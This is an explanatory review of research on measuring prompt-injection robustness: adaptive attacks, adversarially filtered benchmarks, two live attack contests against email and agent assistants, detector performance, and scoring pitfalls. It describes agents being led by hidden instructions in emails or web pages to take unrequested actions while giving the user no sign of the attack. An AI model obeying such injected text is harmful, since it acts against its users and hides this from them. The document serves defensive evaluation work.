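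Much of the recent evidence concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several published defences on a small open model. It compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive attack, which was revised in response to the defence. On average, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive ones 41.8%. On a second model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. However, the fixed attacks were run on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 that the paper describes as vulnerable, so easier targets may account for part of the increase. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger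 change across 12 defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of them.

An adaptive attacker usually gets more attempts and more information, and either could explain the higher success rate. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three leading language models attack and defend in 945 simulated battles over 21 scenarios. Attackers succeeded in 0 to 1% of battles in the first round, depending on the defender, and in 7.9 to 16.8% within 15 rounds. To separate the two explanations, they gave attackers in three of the scenarios 15 attempts each, but let only some of them see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies. The attackers with this information won 13 of 36 battles, and those without it won none. The sample is small, but the result suggests that what the attacker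 learned mattered more than the number of attempts.

Jain and colleagues also saved the inputs from 62 battles that the attacker won and replayed them. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials against the defender they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. If an organiser built a test set from the inputs that beat one defender, that defender would therefore look much worse than its rivals.

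### Cases chosen because a model failed

Some language benchmarks work this way. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote pairs of sentences to make a particular model misjudge whether one sentence followed from the other. The test set contains only pairs that the model got wrong and that other people had checked.

Choosing test items because one model got them wrong biases the ranking against that model. Suppose that models A and B are both 90% accurate on 10,000 items and make their mistakes independently. If the organiser keeps only the 1,000 items that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores about 90%. A third model with 80% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would score about 80% and also beat A, although it is less accurate on the full set. Real models share many mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. Keeping half of the test set private would not reveal the problem, because both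 halves would contain only items that A got wrong.

Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that building a test from cases an existing model gets wrong rewards developers for models that are different without being better. A developer could even avoid the existing model's training data so that the new model makes different mistakes, and the test would have few items that reveal them.

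Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how far a model falls in the rankings when the test items are selected to be hard for it. They took four language datasets and 18 models, used each model in turn to filter out the items it found easy, and ranked all 18 on the rest. They trained the ranked models separately from the copies that did the filtering. Even so, nearly every model fell several places on the items its own copy had selected, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall.

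The rankings also changed depending on which other model did the filtering. Some of this was probably noise. On one dataset, most models scored between 80 and 90% before filtering, but after the strongest model filtered it, they all scored between about 35 and 45%, close to guessing. With scores this close, a few items could change a model's rank. The filtering also tended to keep items on which human labellers had disagreed, so the comparison depended heavily on the most disputed labels.

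Phang and colleagues had less data on tests that people write to fool a model. On the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, most models scored about as well as guessing, but the model the writers had targeted did markedly worse. The 18 models included only two of the targeted ones, too few for a firm conclusion.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) goes further and calls absolute scores on adversarially collected tests meaningless as measures of what a model can do. Whether the scores can still rank models is a separate question. An organiser who wants a ranking should at least leave out the model used to collect the cases, and preferably its close relatives.

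### Why a moving benchmark can stall

A benchmark can also go through many rounds, with people finding the latest model's failures, developers training on them, and the cycle starting again. Supporters of *Dynabench* (2021), a platform for this, hoped that a moving target would not wear out as a fixed one does. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analysed a simple version:

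1. Developers train a model whose error on the current data is at most ε.
2. People find all of that model's mistakes on the population of interest.
3. The organiser mixes these mistakes with the original data and all the earlier mistakes, and a new round begins.

After three rounds, the developers combine their models by majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three models are wrong, and training on earlier mistakes makes this rare. If the original data are representative and the organiser mixes everything equally, half of the second model's training data are the first model's mistakes. The second model's error on that half is at most 2ε, so the first two models are both wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of the population. Adding the limits for the other two pairs, 3ε² and 6ε², limits the vote's error to 11ε². If each model has an error of 1%, the vote has an error of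 at most 0.11%.

Adding more rounds may not help. By the tenth round, each source makes up only a tenth of the mixture, so a model can meet its overall target and still do badly on cases that earlier models had learned to handle. Shirali and colleagues prove that no other way of weighting the sources guarantees an error much below the order of ε². This is a worst-case result, and real benchmarks may do better, but progress also stalled after a few rounds in their simulations on two popular datasets. Running several such sequences and combining their models reduces the error to the order of ε³ but is much harder to organise.

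Wrong labels make the problem worse. If 2% of the labels are wrong and a model answers every item correctly, every "failure" people find is a labelling mistake, and developers will learn to reproduce those mistakes in the next round.

These results give organisers a reason to keep a representative test alongside the adversarial one, as Bowman and Dahl also suggest. The results don't show that a moving benchmark ranks models badly, because they are about whether models keep improving. Bowman and Dahl would also hold occasional competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid cases that beat each system. Every entrant then faces attacks aimed at its own weaknesses, which removes the unfairness of testing everyone on one model's failures.

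### Two contests with live attackers

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest of roughly this kind. Participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it take an action its user had not asked for. They knew in general terms how each defence worked and received feedback on every submission. The main phase began in December 2024 and lasted eight weeks. In it, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions against 40 combinations of task, language model and defence, and fewer than 1% of the submissions succeeded completely. The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase for five weeks, with 24 combinations, 110 additional teams and 90,916 submissions.

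Afterwards they ran several detectors on every attack that had triggered the forbidden action, whether or not a defence had caught it at the time. The first phase produced 25,323 of these attacks and the second produced 3,688.

| Detector | Caught, first phase | Caught, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| A language model asked to flag attacks | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
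| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Text classifier, newer version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| Text classifier, older version | 60.4% | 42.5% |

TaskTracker looks for changes in a language model's internal activity when it reads an email, while the text classifiers use only the text. The older classifier's detection rate was 18 percentage points lower on the second phase's attacks than on the first's, so a fixed test set of first-phase attacks would have overstated how well it would do a few months later. But TaskTracker did better on the later attacks, so they were not harder for every detector. The top three detectors from the first phase finished in reverse order in the second, while the bottom three kept their places.

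Abdelnabi and colleagues warn against crediting any one defence with the lower success rate in the second phase, because they changed several things at once. Defences and attacks both changed, as did the attackers and some of the tasks, so the contest was not a controlled comparison.

The second contest compared how well language models resist prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply met further conditions, such as giving the user no sign of the attack. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Anthropic, which makes Claude, had proposed the contest, and other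 companies with models in it helped design the scenarios. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which made it harder to favour or single out a company's model.

Dziemian and colleagues then built a fixed list of 2,679 attacks, taking up to nine successful ones per model and scenario, and replayed it on every model. Four models that could not process images faced only 2,449 of the attacks. The list shows how much depends on whose failures an organiser collects:

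- Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus.
- Attacks that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time, and on Opus itself at least 50% of the time.

Opus was the most robust model in the contest, but it would have looked ordinary on a test made only from attacks that had already succeeded against it, and at least one rival would have looked safer. This doesn't show in the full list because only 44 of its attacks were originally collected against Opus, compared with 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks from the full list succeeded against Opus 2.5% of the time, or about 67 times, and a third or more of those successes came from the 44.

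A list of attacks like this also goes out of date. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a plan to keep 4,700 attacks from an earlier contest as a private leaderboard and refresh them through new competitions. Keeping the attacks private makes it harder for developers to train on them, and new contests bring in attackers who have studied newer models.

### Do the rankings survive anyway?

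Rankings mostly survived natural changes in test data even when accuracy fell, and there is some evidence that the best defence against a fixed list of attacks is also the best against a live attacker. Dziemian and colleagues found that their models' ranking stayed largely stable during the contest, and the Claude models also did best on the replayed list. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) tested two programs that defend a simulated computer network. Against a more damaging attacker than the standard scripted one, both programs' losses grew about sixfold, from 187 to 1,116 and from 136 to 843, but the better program stayed ahead.

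*SSP-Bench* (2026) compares how models rank on fixed tests of whether they refuse harmful requests with how they rank on newly generated requests. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.67, so about five in six pairs of models kept their order. When the fixed ranking also included tests of things other than refusal, the correlation fell to about zero. Some apparent reversals therefore come from comparing tests that measure different abilities, which may also be why the three benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) agreed so little on 18 models (median correlation 0.22).

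Other results suggest that a model's rank depends on how it is attacked. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models when the attack reaches them by two different routes. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between routes, close to the 39 expected if the two rankings were unrelated. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate of defeats, but in one scenario attackers beat it in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini 2.5 Pro in only 3. In another, they beat Opus in none and Gemini in 26, so an attacker who can choose the scenario will choose a different one for each model.

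There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, because Miller, Taori and colleagues' explanation for stable rankings does not cover changes chosen by someone who knows the models.

Large differences between defences probably persist when the attackers change, at least if the attacks come by the same route. The evidence that small differences persist is much weaker. The stable ranking in the contest by Dziemian and colleagues came from one group of participants, and the attacks they replayed came from the same people, so neither result is an independent check. Rice and colleagues had only two defenders, and their attackers followed a script.

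None of these studies included the experiment needed to settle the question. It would test perhaps 20 defences, including several with nearly equal scores on a fixed list, and two separate groups of attackers would attack every defence with the same budget. If the fixed list predicted each group's ranking of the defences about as well as the groups predicted each other's, the list, which takes less effort, would be good enough for choosing a defence.

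### How to report an adversarial score

A contest can give very different attack success rates for the same model, depending on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, but they beat it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The 35% figure is more relevant to someone whose attackers can keep trying, because the 0.5% figure describes a typical attempt by this group of people.

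Success rates therefore mean little without the number of attempts allowed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The researchers had judged the weaker method on a single response to each request. They had given the stronger one 392 responses and used a scoring program to pick the most promising. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

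1 − (1 − p)^k

so a 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% after 392. An organiser should give every defence the same budget and publish the success rate at several points along the way. In the battles run by Jain and colleagues, it was still rising after 15 rounds.

When there are several attacks, an organiser can report the most successful one or count a case as lost if any attack beats it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends counting case by case. If five attacks each beat a different 10% of cases, the best single attack succeeds on 10%, but an attacker who can pick the right one for each case succeeds on 50%. The case-by-case figure can only go up as the organiser adds attacks, so every entry has to face the same set. It can also include lucky successes, and rerunning the successful attacks shows how many are reliable.

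The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can distort a ranking too. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes that the judge counts) × α + (share of failures that it wrongly counts) × (1 − α)

Suppose that attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge marks 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successful on the first system, the measured success rate is 46%. If it marks 90% and 30% as successful on the second, the measured rate is 60%. The first system looks 14 points safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on the two systems. The organiser should have people check a separate sample of the judge's decisions for each entry.

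Defenders' own tests are not enough for a final score. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. An attack may also fail only because it is poor. *RAISED* (2026) ran an automated attack against its own defence, but the program never received a signal showing which attempts were better, so the researchers declined to report the failure as evidence of robustness.

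The closest equivalent of a private leaderboard is a final round in which entrants can no longer change their defences and new attackers study those defences. The attackers should be new because entrants will have tuned their defences against the old ones. New attackers may also be less skilled, so the organiser should give them the earlier attacks and enough time to learn from them. The same teams should attack every finalist, in a random order, because what they learn from one defence will help them with the next.

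When the test cases are adversarial, precision depends more on the number of independent teams than on the number of attempts. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. LLMail-Inject reports the share of teams that eventually beat each defence, which stops one persistent team from dominating the result. On one of the four tasks in the first phase, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried beat the text classifier and 17% beat all the defences combined. In the second phase, nobody beat the combined defences on that model. But even if 30 independent teams had tried and failed, up to about 10% of similar teams might still succeed.
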